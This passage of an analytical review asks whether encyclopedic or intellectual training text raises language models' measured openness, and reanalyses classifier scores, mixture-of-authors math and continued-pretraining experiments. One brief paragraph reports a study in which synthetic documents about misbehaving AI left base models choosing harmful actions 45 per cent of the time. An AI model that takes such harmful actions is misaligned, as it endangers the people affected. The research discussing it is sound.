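The sentence about a day at the museum shows more about the writer's curiosity, but it contains only one article, one preposition and two uses of "I". The sentence about the collection has three articles, two prepositions, no personal pronouns and the word "century". A program that had learned only these cues would rate the collection sentence as more open, although its writer may have no interest in maps.

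Word cues work reasonably well within one setting because everyone there is doing a similar kind of writing. If one Facebook user writes "the" more often than another, the difference may reflect their interests. But Hilliard and colleagues' conjecture depends on comparing different kinds of text, and if "the" is more common on Wikipedia than on Facebook, the difference mostly reflects the purpose of an encyclopedia.

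The blog results support the guess that the intellect facet is involved. Bloggers who scored high on intellect used more articles and prepositions, fewer pronouns and fewer positive emotion words. They favoured words such as "argument", "knowledge", "evidence" and "historical". Bloggers with strong artistic interests used more positive emotion words and wrote about beauty, music, flowers and the sky, but they didn't use more articles and prepositions. Encyclopedic prose is therefore much closer to the writing of people who like ideas than to the writing of people who like art.

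Saeteros, Gallardo-Pujol and Ortiz-Martínez (2025), in *Text speaks louder*, trained personality classifiers on 2,479 essays by people who spent 20 minutes writing whatever came to mind. They estimated how much each word contributed to the classifiers' decisions and report that the influential words for the Big Five fit the theory behind the traits. This suggests that the classifiers respond to more than style and other superficial features. But all the essays came from the same writing task, so the result doesn't show how the classifiers would classify an encyclopedia article.

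The personality that readers or programs find in Wikipedia's articles may differ from that of its editors. Gururangan and colleagues cite research showing that a relatively small number of people write most of the content, and that men and city dwellers are overrepresented. These facts are not direct evidence of how open the editors are. An encyclopedia's impersonal style would leave even unusually curious editors little room to show their curiosity, and editors with average curiosity could write the same noun-heavy sentences.

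### Openness scores for Wikipedia, novels and web pages

Karra and colleagues scored training text directly, using samples from four corpora: English Wikipedia, BookCorpus, part of the web text that OpenAI had set aside when training GPT-2, and WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia's best articles. They wanted to compare the corpora with models trained on them, but their scores are also evidence about whether informative text reads as open.

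They used a zero-shot classifier, a program that can apply labels without training on examples of them. The classifier receives a sentence and judges whether statements such as "This response is characterized by openness" follow from it. For each trait, it weighs a label for the high end against one for the low end and produces a probability, $p$. The researchers stretch this onto a scale from 1 to 5:

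$$\text{score} = 1 + 4p$$

A sentence that fits both labels equally well has a probability of 0.5 and scores 3, the neutral point.

Openness ranked fourth of the five traits in Wikipedia, behind agreeableness, extraversion and emotional stability. It also ranked fourth in the GPT-2 web text and third in BookCorpus, a collection of novels. The scores were generally above 3, but Karra and colleagues describe WikiText-103 as predominantly neutral and attribute this to its factual content. When they gave the classifier whole documents instead of sentences or short paragraphs, most scores fell close to 3, partly because many sentences stated facts.

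This is weak evidence against the idea that encyclopedic text is especially open. Extraversion ranked first or second in all four corpora and conscientiousness ranked last in each, but Wikipedia's best articles seem unlikely to sound more sociable than organised. The classifier may match some labels more easily than others whatever the text, in which case we can learn little about Wikipedia from the order of the traits.

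The labels for openness are also poorly chosen. Karra and colleagues set "openness" against "closeness", which usually means intimacy or nearness, not a closed mind. A sentence about two close friends could therefore score lower on openness for reasons unrelated to curiosity. "Openness" can also suggest frankness or, as Soto and John noted, sociability.

Openness could rank fourth within Wikipedia and still be higher there than in ordinary web pages. The conjecture depends on that second comparison, because Wikipedia would raise the corpus average only if it scored higher than other text. Karra and colleagues scored the GPT-2 web text, but Reddit users had selected those pages, and many of them are news. A fairer test would compare Wikipedia with a random sample of Common Crawl. It would also use a second classifier, because one trained on Facebook updates might rate factual prose as very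 open, whereas Karra and colleagues' program rated it close to neutral.

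## How next-word training passes traits of text to the model

Even if encyclopedias read as more open than other text, a model would still have to carry that quality into what it writes about its hobbies or weaknesses. Karra and colleagues hypothesize that a prompted model produces text with the personality traits of its training corpus. The simplest version of this hypothesis is that a model takes on the average character of all its training text. The mathematics of next-word training supports that version only for a model that writes without a prompt.

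### The training objective

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, give the standard formulation. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Training adjusts the model to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible over the whole corpus:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

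The loss is small when the model gives high probabilities to the words that come next in the text. Suppose the words "The museum holds a" occur many times in a corpus, followed by "collection" 70 per cent of the time and "concert" 30 per cent. A model that assigns these probabilities has an average loss of 0.61 on the next word. With probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent the loss is 0.76, and with 50 and 50 it is 0.69. The loss is lowest when the model matches the corpus, whether the writing in it is curious or dull.

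If a model matched its corpus perfectly and wrote without a prompt, drawing each word according to the probabilities it had learned, its texts would be like passages picked at random from the corpus, so their average openness would equal the corpus average.

Real models write text that roughly resembles their training text. *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* (Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) studied SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public training corpora. The researchers searched each corpus for the passages closest in meaning to what the models wrote. The models' unprompted text was closer to the corpus than their continuations of Reddit posts and academic papers. The study measured similarity of meaning, though, and a text can repeat a passage's content without its style.

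*Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity* (2021) reports that generated text reproduces only some of the statistical patterns of the training text, and that the result depends on how researchers sample words from the model. According to *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022), models give too little probability to rare but well-formed sequences. Hilliard and colleagues limited each choice to the 40 most likely tokens, which would cut rare words further. Some words typical of open writers, such as "poet", may therefore be rarer in a model's output than in its training text.

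### A mixture of authors

A prompt changes the calculation, because the model now has to predict what follows that particular opening. Different kinds of author would continue it differently, and some are more likely than others to have written it. The prediction is therefore an average over author types, weighted by how probable each type is given the prompt. For a prompt $x$, a continuation $y$ and author types $a$,

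$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_a p(a \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, a)$$

The weights follow from Bayes' rule:

$$p(a \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid a)\, p(a)}{\sum_b p(x \mid b)\, p(b)}$$

Here $p(a)$ is the author type's share of the corpus and $p(x \mid a)$ is the probability that such an author would write the prompt. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses a formula of this form, with "concepts" in place of authors. One of these concepts is the Wikipedia biography, which typically moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation. The paper's proofs assume an idealised corpus that the model has learned exactly.

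A small example shows what the weights do to openness. Suppose a corpus consists of encyclopedia articles (10 per cent) and forum posts (90 per cent), all of the same length, and that the articles score 4.0 for openness and the posts 3.0. Suppose also that a forum writer is 100 times as likely as an encyclopedia writer to begin with "My hobbies are", whereas an encyclopedia writer is four times as likely to begin with "Rainbows form when". For the rainbow prompt, the weight on encyclopedia writers is

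$$\frac{4 \times 0.10}{4 \times 0.10 + 1 \times 0.90} = 0.31$$

and the expected openness is 0.31 × 4.0 + 0.69 × 3.0 = 3.31. The table adds the result of doubling the encyclopedia share:

| Prompt | Expected openness with 10% encyclopedia text | With 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.20 |
| "Rainbows form when" | 3.31 | 3.50 |
| "My hobbies are" | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Doubling the encyclopedia text makes the explanation of rainbows noticeably more open but raises the openness of the answer about hobbies by only about 0.001.

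The expected score is an average over many completions, and a single completion need not blend different authors' traits. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, showed this with an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 short articles. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and a third believed both sets even where they contradicted each other. Andreas trained a small language model on the articles without author labels. Of the texts it produced, 31 per cent were consistent with an author of the first type, 33 per cent with one of the second, and 36 per cent only with an author who believed both sets. A simple classifier given the model's internal state halfway through an article could identify the author type 98 per cent of the time.

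Models that learn from real text also respond to cues about its source. Keskar and colleagues trained their model, CTRL, on passages that each began with a label naming their source. Given the opening "Anarchism is" and the label for Wikipedia, CTRL wrote a definition and a history of the term. With the label for books, it wrote a first-person political tract in favor of anarchism. The model can also estimate which source a passage most likely came from, which corresponds to the weight $p(a \mid x)$ in the formula.

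Ordinary training can produce this sensitivity too. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) found that a conventionally trained model wrote less toxic text when the prompt began with Wikipedia's web address. The effect was larger in a model that had seen web addresses during training. The experiment measured toxicity rather than openness, but it shows that a few characters can change a general property of a model's prose.

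### GPT-2 compared with its training corpus

Karra and colleagues tested their hypothesis by comparing GPT-2's writing with the set-aside part of WebText, its training corpus of pages linked from Reddit. GPT-2 wrote one set of texts without a prompt and another in response to the 50 statements of a Big Five questionnaire, such as "I am full of ideas". The researchers scored the web pages and both sets of texts with the same zero-shot classifier.

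The researchers compared the scores using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. A distance of 0 means the two distributions are identical.

| Trait | Distance from WebText, no prompt | Distance from WebText, questionnaire prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.025 | 0.139 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.077 | 0.427 |
| Extraversion | 0.048 | 0.630 |
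| Agreeableness | 0.102 | 0.205 |
| Emotional stability | 0.032 | 0.154 |

Without a prompt, GPT-2's scores on all five traits were close to those of its corpus, as expected for a model trained to predict that text. The questionnaire prompts moved all five scores further from the corpus. Extraversion moved furthest, to 13 times its unprompted distance. Openness was the closest to the corpus both with and without prompts, but the prompts still increased its distance more than fivefold.

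Karra and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 inherits the traits of its training data. But they prefer the prompted scores as a measure of the model's personality, because WebText is mostly factual and random text from the model may show little character. This preference weakens their hypothesis, which concerns prompted text, because the corpus predicts GPT-2's scores best when the model is not prompted with statements about itself. The mixture formula would explain the difference, since few of the news articles in WebText begin with a statement like "I am the life of the party".

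The size of the openness shift is hard to judge. If the distances are in points on the 1-to-5 trait scale, 0.139 is small. But in a related table, the researchers give the distances a range from 0 to 1. If they first converted the scores to that range, 0.139 would be more than half a point on the trait scale.

The comparison also lacks a control, because Karra and colleagues did not measure how far GPT-2's unprompted text is from Wikipedia or BookCorpus. Their classifier rated much factual text as close to neutral, so any two collections of mostly factual text might have scored close together. A distance of 0.025 would be stronger evidence of inheritance if GPT-2's text had been clearly further from corpora the model was not trained on.

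### Openness scores for six models

Karra and colleagues also gave the questionnaire prompts to five other models. Their median openness scores include the best single piece of evidence for the conjecture:

| Model | Main training text, according to Karra and colleagues | Openness |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL | Wikipedia's best articles | 4.02 |
| GPT-3 | Web pages, Wikipedia and other text | 3.78 |
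| GPT-3.5-Turbo | As GPT-3, plus human feedback | 3.78 |
| LLaMA | Mostly web pages | 3.62 |
| XLNet | Books and Wikipedia | 3.55 |
| GPT-2 | Reddit-linked web pages | 2.97 |

Transformer-XL, a 2019 model from Carnegie Mellon University and Google, was trained only on encyclopedia articles and scored highest on openness. It was also the only one of the six models that scored higher on openness than on the other four traits. GPT-2, whose corpus excluded Wikipedia pages, scored lowest, and XLNet came between them. This is the order we would expect for the three models if encyclopedias made models open.

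Reply length is the main confound. GPT-2's replies ran to several sentences, while those of Transformer-XL, XLNet and GPT-3 were single sentences. Karra and colleagues found that the classifier gives long passages scores near 3, and all five of GPT-2's trait scores lie between 2.97 and 3.41. When they rescored GPT-2 using only the first sentence of each reply, its openness distribution moved by a Wasserstein distance of 0.591. Using the median of each reply's sentences moved it by 0.610. Openness was the trait most affected by this choice. Both shifts are about as large as the gap between GPT-2 and XLNet, which is 0.58 points on the trait scale. The published distances don't give the direction of the shift, so it is unclear whether scoring single sentences throughout would narrow the gap or widen it.

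Transformer-XL's openness score of 4.02 also fits poorly with the largely neutral scores of its training corpus, WikiText-103. If the model had simply inherited the average character of this text, it should have scored near 3. The higher score must come from something else, perhaps from how a model trained on almost no first-person writing continues a first-person statement. High openness in a model trained on Wikipedia is therefore weaker evidence for the conjecture than it first appears.

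Openness scores for the remaining models don't rise with the share of encyclopedic text either. Karra and colleagues describe XLNet as trained only on books and Wikipedia, which made up about 9 per cent of LLaMA's corpus, yet LLaMA scored slightly higher. The six models also differ in size and design, and one was trained with human feedback.

### How context changes a model's test answers

Caron and Srivastava (2023), in *Manipulating the Perceived Personality Traits of Language Models*, turned the 50 IPIP questionnaire items into sentences with a gap, such as "I {blank} have a vivid imagination". They recorded which of "never", "rarely", "sometimes", "often" and "always" the model gave the highest probability. They tested the smallest GPT-2 model and BERT, which learned to fill gaps in text from books and Wikipedia.

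Without any added context, BERT scored 25 out of 40 for openness and GPT-2 scored 28. These scores fall at the 24th and 39th percentiles among about a million people who had taken the questionnaire, so both models scored as less open than the typical person. BERT, the lower scorer, was trained on books and an encyclopedia. GPT-2 was trained on web pages, although Caron and Srivastava list its training text as books. This result counts against the conjecture for questionnaire scores, but it covers only two models, and the answers may partly reflect how common words like "often" are in each corpus.

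The researchers then placed a short text before the questions. In their first experiment, this text was a completed test item, such as "I am always the life of the party", and they predicted from its wording whether the trait score should rise or fall. Across all traits, predicted and actual changes correlated at .40 for BERT and .54 for GPT-2. Part of the correlation arose because a model repeated the answer in the added text when the same item appeared in the test. After the researchers corrected for that, the correlations fell to .25 for BERT and .40 for GPT-2.

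Their second experiment used 1,119 replies from Reddit threads in which people described their own personalities. Used as context, individual replies raised BERT's openness score by up to 9 points or lowered it by up to 11. They raised GPT-2's score by up to 4 points or lowered it by up to 15. The standard deviation among people is 6.3 points, so a single reply could lower GPT-2's score by more than two standard deviations. Without context, the two models' scores differed by only 3 points.

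Caron and Srivastava also collected personality descriptions from 404 people who had taken the questionnaire. After a model received someone's description, its answers correlated with that person's scores at up to .44 for BERT and .48 for GPT-2. The mixture formula predicts this, because a self-description makes some kinds of author much more probable than others.

Simple word association could explain part of the result. "Hang out with" was among the phrases that raised BERT's openness score, and "boring" was among those that lowered GPT-2's. Neither has much to do with an interest in ideas or art. A positive tone in the context may have made positive answers more likely without the model estimating anything about the author.

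*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) distinguishes stationary traits, which stay the same over an interaction, from reflective traits, which mirror the context. Openness was at least partly reflective in Caron and Srivastava's experiments, but it does not respond to every cue. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a model that scored very high on traits such as narcissism and psychopathy when its instructions contained an invented word. The word also lowered agreeableness and conscientiousness and raised extraversion and neuroticism, but openness changed little. This may be because ruthless characters in the training text are sometimes curious and sometimes not, so a cue for ruthlessness carries little information about openness.

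### First-person prompts and encyclopedic text

The mixture formula suggests that the encyclopedia share of a corpus matters little for questionnaire scores, though neither Karra and colleagues nor Caron and Srivastava tested this inference. Encyclopedias rarely contain statements such as "I have a vivid imagination", so the model should continue such a statement as a forum writer or memoirist would. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) similarly argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that to predict how a forum discussion continues, a base model has to simulate the participants, including their writing styles and personality traits.

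Recording only the most probable answer would reduce the influence of encyclopedias further. If writers who would answer 5 had 30 per cent of the weight and writers who would answer 3 had the other 70 per cent, the recorded answer would be 3, the same as if the corpus had included none of the more open writers.

The prose that Hilliard and colleagues scored also began with first-person statements, such as "My hobbies are" and "My weaknesses are", so the researchers looked for the influence of encyclopedias where the formula predicts very little. Encyclopedic text should have more effect on expository answers, such as an explanation of rainbows, because either an encyclopedia or a forum might contain them.

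Informative text could still affect first-person writing in two ways. First, models don't separate authors as cleanly as the formula does. Andreas notes that they sometimes contradict themselves within a passage, which shouldn't happen if a model has correctly identified a coherent author. A model uses the same internal numbers for all kinds of text, so some encyclopedic style may carry over into its self-descriptions. XLNet's four-point lead over GPT-2 could be an example. The second way is through quality filters, which select among forum posts and personal essays as well as reference pages. If they favour posts by bookish people, the first-person writers in the corpus will be more open on average, whatever the share of Wikipedia.

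A model might also learn something about encyclopedia writers as people and apply it elsewhere. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, define a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, even when the speaker writes formally at work and casually with friends. A model could connect the two kinds of writing if its corpus showed the same person doing both. But a Wikipedia article doesn't identify its editors, so the model has little chance to learn from the text how they describe themselves.

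All of this applies most directly to base models. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) traces internal representations of traits such as sycophancy back to pretraining, but later training changes how a model responds to an open prompt. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), a base model asked to think of a food spreads its probability over many foods, while a post-trained model largely settles on one before it answers. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) reports that base models simply continued the opening of a text, whereas assistants tended to summarise or analyse it unless the researchers told them to continue. An assistant given a questionnaire item is therefore likely to answer as an assistant, and much less likely to continue as a forum writer who might have written it.

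## Experiments that change the training text

Comparing existing models can't isolate the effect of training text on openness, because the models also differ in size, design and later training. An experiment can hold these constant by training copies of one model on different text. Researchers then give every copy the same personality test. If a copy trained on encyclopedias scores higher on openness than one trained on office email, the text is the likely reason.

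Most of these experiments use continued pretraining, which is further next-word training of a finished model on a chosen body of text. This takes much less computation than training a new model for every corpus. But the finished model has already learned from other text, probably including Wikipedia. The experiments therefore measure the effect of adding more of a certain kind of text, which may differ from the effect of leaving that kind out entirely.

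### Eleven variants of one base model

Wang, Zhuang and Liu come closest to testing the conjecture in *Experiences Build Characters* (2026). They began with Llama-3-8B, a base model from Meta with about eight billion parameters, so post-training played no part in its scores. They took text from the Pile, a public collection divided into named corpora, and left out the parts known to be under copyright. They drew about 68.6 million tokens from each corpus, matching the size of the smallest, a set of classic books from Project Gutenberg. They then trained 11 variants of the model, each on one, two or three corpora.

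Every variant took the Machine Personality Inventory, a test of 1,000 multiple-choice items that gives each Big Five trait a score from 1 to 5. The table lists the results for openness, together with a measure of how varied each variant's training text was:

| Text used for continued pretraining | Openness | Change from base model | Lexical diversity of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers, Wikipedia | 3.27 | +0.14 | 0.084 |
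| Science papers, philosophy papers, biomedical grant abstracts | 3.14 | +0.01 | 0.059 |
| Philosophy papers, US court opinions | 3.13 | 0.00 | 0.064 |
| None (base model) | 3.13 | | |
| Gutenberg books | 3.12 | −0.01 | 0.073 |
| Biomedical papers, biomedical grant abstracts | 3.05 | −0.08 | 0.074 |
| Technical questions and answers, computer code | 3.00 | −0.13 | 0.069 |
| Science papers, mathematics | 2.95 | −0.18 | 0.050 |
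| Technology discussions, computer code | 2.93 | −0.20 | 0.079 |
| Gutenberg books, Wikipedia | 2.88 | −0.25 | 0.124 |
| Office email, technical questions and answers, technology discussions | 2.84 | −0.29 | 0.082 |
| US court opinions | 2.77 | −0.36 | 0.059 |

Two of the 11 variants were trained on Wikipedia, both in combination with other text, because Wang and colleagues chose combinations to suit characters such as a "Health Advisor" and a "Cultural Scholar", with suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5. But each of the two has a near match without Wikipedia, and the two comparisons give opposite results. The variant trained on biomedical papers and Wikipedia has the highest openness of the 11, 0.22 above the one trained on biomedical papers and grant abstracts. The variant trained on Gutenberg books and Wikipedia has the third lowest, 0.24 below the one trained on Gutenberg books alone.

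Books alone made no difference, since the Gutenberg variant scored within 0.01 of the base model. The Gutenberg books are out-of-copyright classics, so the result may not hold for modern non-fiction. None of the corpora consists of news (Hacker News is a technology discussion site), so news, one of the conjecture's three kinds of text, remains untested.

Even the highest score is below the averages of 3.47 and 3.72 that DeYoung and colleagues found in their two groups of people, although they used different items to measure openness.

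### How much of the difference could be noise

A score based on a limited number of items is only an estimate, because another set of openness items would have produced a slightly different average. The standard error measures this uncertainty. It depends on the spread of the answers, $\sigma$, and the number of items, $n$. Wang and colleagues report a spread of 1.44 for the base model's openness answers. They don't give the number of openness items, but an even split of 1,000 items among five traits would give 200. The standard error would then be

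$$SE = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{1.44}{\sqrt{200}} \approx 0.10$$

For the variants it ranges from about 0.08 to 0.11. The difference between two models contains the uncertainty of both:

$$SE_{\text{difference}} \approx \sqrt{0.10^2 + 0.10^2} \approx 0.14$$

By the usual rule of two standard errors, a difference smaller than about 0.28 could easily be noise. All the models answered the same items, so if they tended to agree about individual items, the real limit would be somewhat lower.

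Only two variants differ from the base model by more than 0.28, and both scored lower. One was trained on court opinions, the other on office email and online discussions. Noise could explain the rise after training on biomedical papers and Wikipedia, the fall after training on Gutenberg books and Wikipedia, and the differences in the two matched comparisons for Wikipedia. The gap of 0.39 between the two Wikipedia variants is harder to attribute to noise, but Wikipedia can't explain it, because both variants were trained on it.

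As a group, the 11 variants differ by more than the choice of items would explain. If they all had the same true openness, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.09, but the actual figure is 0.15. Something else probably adds to the spread, though it may not be the subject or style of the text. Wang and colleagues report only one training run for each variant, and a second run with the same text in a different order might have given a different score. Repeated runs would be needed to tell how much of the remaining spread comes from the corpus.

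The variants may also have received different amounts of text. Wang and colleagues write that their sampling gave every variant the same amount, but they describe drawing an equal sample from each corpus. If they sampled that way, a variant with three corpora received three times as much text as a variant with one.

Another difficulty is that continued pretraining can change scores whatever the text is about. All 11 variants scored lower than the base model on extraversion, although their corpora had little in common. Eight of them also scored lower on openness. The experiment doesn't include a variant trained on more general web text, which would have shown how much of this comes from further training itself. The two Wikipedia variants also had the largest drop on science and mathematics questions in a standard knowledge test, from 53 per cent correct to about 46. A change in their questionnaire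 answers could be part of this wider disruption.

The answers suggest that the test measured little personality in any of these models. The base model averaged 3.13 on openness, with a spread of 1.44. Picking at random from 1 to 5 would give an average of 3.0, with a spread of 1.41. The model's answers are hard to tell apart from random ones, though this doesn't prove that it answered at random.

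### Does varied vocabulary make a model more open?

Wang and colleagues suggest that text with a varied vocabulary makes a model more open by exposing it to a wider range of meanings, which enhances its "imagination", while repetitive text lowers openness. If so, encyclopedias and literature might raise openness because of their large vocabularies.

The researchers measured variety with the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a sample divided by the total number of words. "The cat saw the dog" has four different words out of five, a ratio of 0.8. The ratio is much lower in long samples because common words repeat, so the researchers used 200,000 tokens from each variant's training text. Their main example is the variant trained on science papers and mathematics, which had the least varied text and an openness score of 2.95, below the base model's.

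A single variant can't establish the pattern, but the published figures allow a test across all 11. The correlation between the type-token ratio, $t$, and openness, $o$, is

$$r = \frac{\sum (t_i - \bar t)(o_i - \bar o)}{\sqrt{\sum (t_i - \bar t)^2 \sum (o_i - \bar o)^2}} = \frac{-0.00382}{\sqrt{0.00384 \times 0.226}} \approx -0.13$$

The proposal predicts a clearly positive correlation between text variety and openness. The actual correlation is slightly negative, and with 11 variants its margin of error runs from about −0.68 to 0.51, so the data are compatible with no relationship or a moderate one in either direction. The result depends heavily on the variant trained on Gutenberg books and Wikipedia, which had by far the most varied text and a low openness score. Without that variant, the correlation becomes 0.21, still too weak to distinguish from zero.

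Two other variants scored differently for openness even though their training texts had the same type-token ratio, 0.059. The variant trained on court opinions scored 2.77, and the one trained on a mixture of science papers, philosophy papers and grant abstracts scored 3.14.

Impersonal style also did little to make a model describe itself as open, though a text classifier may rate impersonal prose as open. The researchers measured how far words such as "it" and "they" outnumber words such as "I" and "you" in each text, and this index correlates with openness at only 0.09 across the variants.

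### Academic papers and online discussion

The results better fit a looser version of the conjecture, which counts academic writing as intellectual text along with encyclopedias. The five variants whose text included academic papers average 3.11 for openness, compared with 2.92 for the three trained only on online discussions, technical questions and answers, code or email. But the gap arises because the second group fell below the base model's 3.13, while the academic variants stayed close to it.

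Philosophy papers may have had a separate effect. The variant trained on court opinions and philosophy papers scored 0.36 higher than the one trained on court opinions alone, the largest difference in the experiment between two variants that differ by one added corpus. Such an effect would be consistent with the intellect facet of openness, which includes an interest in philosophical discussion.

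Both patterns come from looking through the table after the fact, though. Eleven variants form 55 pairs, and a few large gaps would probably appear by chance. The variant trained only on court opinions also had the lowest openness of all, even though court opinions are formal, informative and well argued. The looser conjecture would need to explain why legal reasoning doesn't count as intellectual.

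### Chinese Wikipedia and a personality-type test

Pan and Zeng (2023), in *Do LLMs Possess a Personality?*, trained copies of two models, Bloom and OpenLlama, on Chinese Wikipedia without mixing in another corpus. They used about 400 million tokens, several times as much text as Wang and colleagues took from each corpus. Pan and Zeng trained other copies on questions and answers or on examination problems.

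Their test was the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), which sorts people into 16 types by asking them to choose between two options. It has no openness scale. The nearest equivalent is its scale for sensing and intuition, which contrasts attention to concrete facts with interest in ideas and possibilities. The number of intuition answers, out of 26, changed as follows:

| Further training | Bloom | OpenLlama |
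|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 16 |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 13 | 13 |
| Questions and answers | 13 | 14 |
| Examination problems | 12 | 15 |

After training on Wikipedia, Bloom gave one more intuition answer and OpenLlama gave three fewer, so both ended with 13 out of 26, a tie between intuition and sensing. Pan and Zeng report that Bloom's type changed from ISTJ to INTP. The change from S (sensing) to N (intuition) came from that one answer, which turned a 14–12 sensing majority into a tie that the scoring rule counted as intuition.

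OpenLlama gave fewer intuition answers after training on each of the three corpora, so the fall may come from further training rather than from Wikipedia. Pan and Zeng suspect that this model had been trained on too little Chinese beforehand. They find no clear pattern on the sensing and intuition scale for any of their models, and describe the MBTI itself as "just pseudo-science", useful only as a rough indicator. Their experiment is weak evidence for or against the conjecture, but it again shows that training on Wikipedia can be followed by a higher score in one model and a lower one in another.

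### Thoughtful tweets and clickbait

If intellectual text makes models open, shallow text should make them less so. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, trained models on Twitter posts to test whether trivial content harms them. They defined "junk" in two ways. In the first comparison, the junk was short, very popular tweets, and the control text was long tweets that nobody had liked or shared. In the second, GPT-4o-mini separated clickbait, exaggerated claims and superficial posts from accurate, thoughtful or educational tweets. Its labels matched human judges' labels 76 per cent of the time.

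The second comparison is close to the contrast needed to test the conjecture, although a good tweet is very different from an encyclopedia article. Every model except the baseline was trained on about 1.2 million tokens of tweets. All the models, including the baseline, then had the same short round of training on instructions and answers.

The researchers measured personality with TRAIT, a test of 8,000 multiple-choice questions about what to do in particular situations. Each question has two replies typical of people high in a trait and two typical of people low in it. The score is the percentage of high replies, so random choices would give about 50. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the assistant version of the model that Wang and colleagues used, had these openness scores:

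| Share of junk in the tweets | Short, popular tweets as junk | Superficial tweets as junk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69.9 | 56.5 |
| 20% | 69.3 | 59.4 |
| 50% | 55.8 | 55.6 |
| 80% | 60.6 | 59.1 |
| 100% | 70.1 | 73.2 |
| No tweets (baseline) | 52.5 | 52.5 |

The model trained only on superficial tweets scored 16.7 points higher on openness than the one trained only on thoughtful and educational tweets, the opposite of what the conjecture predicts. In the other comparison, the model trained only on junk text and the one trained only on control text scored almost the same, about 17 points above the baseline.

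Xing and colleagues describe openness as one of the good traits that short, popular junk amplified. The figures don't support this for Llama, since its openness was just as high with no junk in the mixture. All ten versions trained on tweets scored above the baseline, which again suggests that further training raised openness and that the quality of the text had little to do with it. This result also makes it less likely that casual conversation lowers openness, which a defender of the conjecture might have argued to explain OPT's low scores.

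The scores don't rise or fall steadily with the share of junk. In the first comparison, openness fell by 13.5 points when the share rose from 20 to 50 per cent, then rose again at 100 per cent. If TRAIT's questions are evenly divided among its eight traits, each score rests on about 1,000 answers and has a standard error of about 1.5 points, much smaller than these changes. Differences between training runs may therefore add more noise than the choice of questions, which would also make the 16.7-point gap less certain than it looks. The same caution applies to Wang and colleagues' experiment, where the standard error covers only the items.

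### Changing the corpus from the start

Continued pretraining adds a small amount of text to a model that is already trained. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens, to test whether text about AI systems affects how a model behaves when it acts as one. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on similar text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent synthetic documents, which described AI systems behaving well for one model and badly for the other.

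The synthetic documents strongly affected the behaviour they described. On questions about high-stakes situations, a model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 45 per cent of the time. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut this to 9 per cent.

Tice and colleagues also gave the base models the TRAIT test, with prompts that addressed them as an AI. They report minimal differences between the models on the Big Five, including openness. The answers of the model trained on filtered text were closest to random, perhaps because that text contained too little about AI for the model to predict how an AI would answer.

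This is only indirect evidence about encyclopedias, because the researchers varied what the text said about AI and kept the rest of the corpus much the same. But the synthetic documents included research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts and textbook chapters, as well as science fiction and film plots. The two models with added documents were each trained on about five billion tokens of them in the main stage of pretraining, roughly twice as much text as Olmo 3's developers took from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. If a small share of informative prose were enough to make a model noticeably more open, these models might have shown some sign of it.

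When the researchers added the synthetic documents only near the end of training, the base models' behaviour changed more than when they spread a larger amount throughout, so late text seems to have a disproportionate influence. Continued-pretraining experiments may therefore exaggerate the effect that the same amount of Wikipedia would have if it were scattered through the corpus. This makes the lack of a consistent rise in Wang and colleagues' results stronger evidence against such an effect.

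Openness is not always this stable. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* also used TRAIT, but compared prompts rather than corpora. When the invented word appeared in the instructions, openness was the only Big Five trait that did not move in the same direction in all five style variants.

### Shakespeare, song lyrics and 4chan

All the results so far come from tests in which a model chooses among fixed answers. There is stronger evidence that training text changes how open a model's prose sounds.

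Hilliard and colleagues included eight specially trained versions of GPT-2 and GPT-J-6B in their study, each tuned on the style of a famous person or on controversial material. These are the openness scores of their prose on the trait-specific prompts:

| Model and training style | Openness (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 48.22 | |
| GPT-2, Shakespeare | 58.30 | +10.08 |
| GPT-2, Michael Jackson | 55.77 | +7.55 |
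| GPT-2, Yann LeCun | 52.02 | +3.80 |
| GPT-2, Rihanna | 45.03 | −3.19 |
| GPT-2, Elon Musk | 44.03 | −4.19 |
| GPT-J-6B | 47.35 | |
| GPT-J-6B, Shakespeare | 63.22 | +15.87 |
| GPT-J-6B, 4chan | 44.01 | −3.34 |
| GPT-J-6B, Shinen | 37.78 | −9.57 |

This training has a large effect on openness, although Hilliard and colleagues call its influence subtle. After training on Shakespeare, the only style they gave to both models, one model gained 10 points and the other 16, while the scores of the 27 ordinary models in the main table span only 14. The lower score after training on 4chan, an anonymous forum known for crude and abusive posts, fits the idea that less intellectual text makes prose sound less open.

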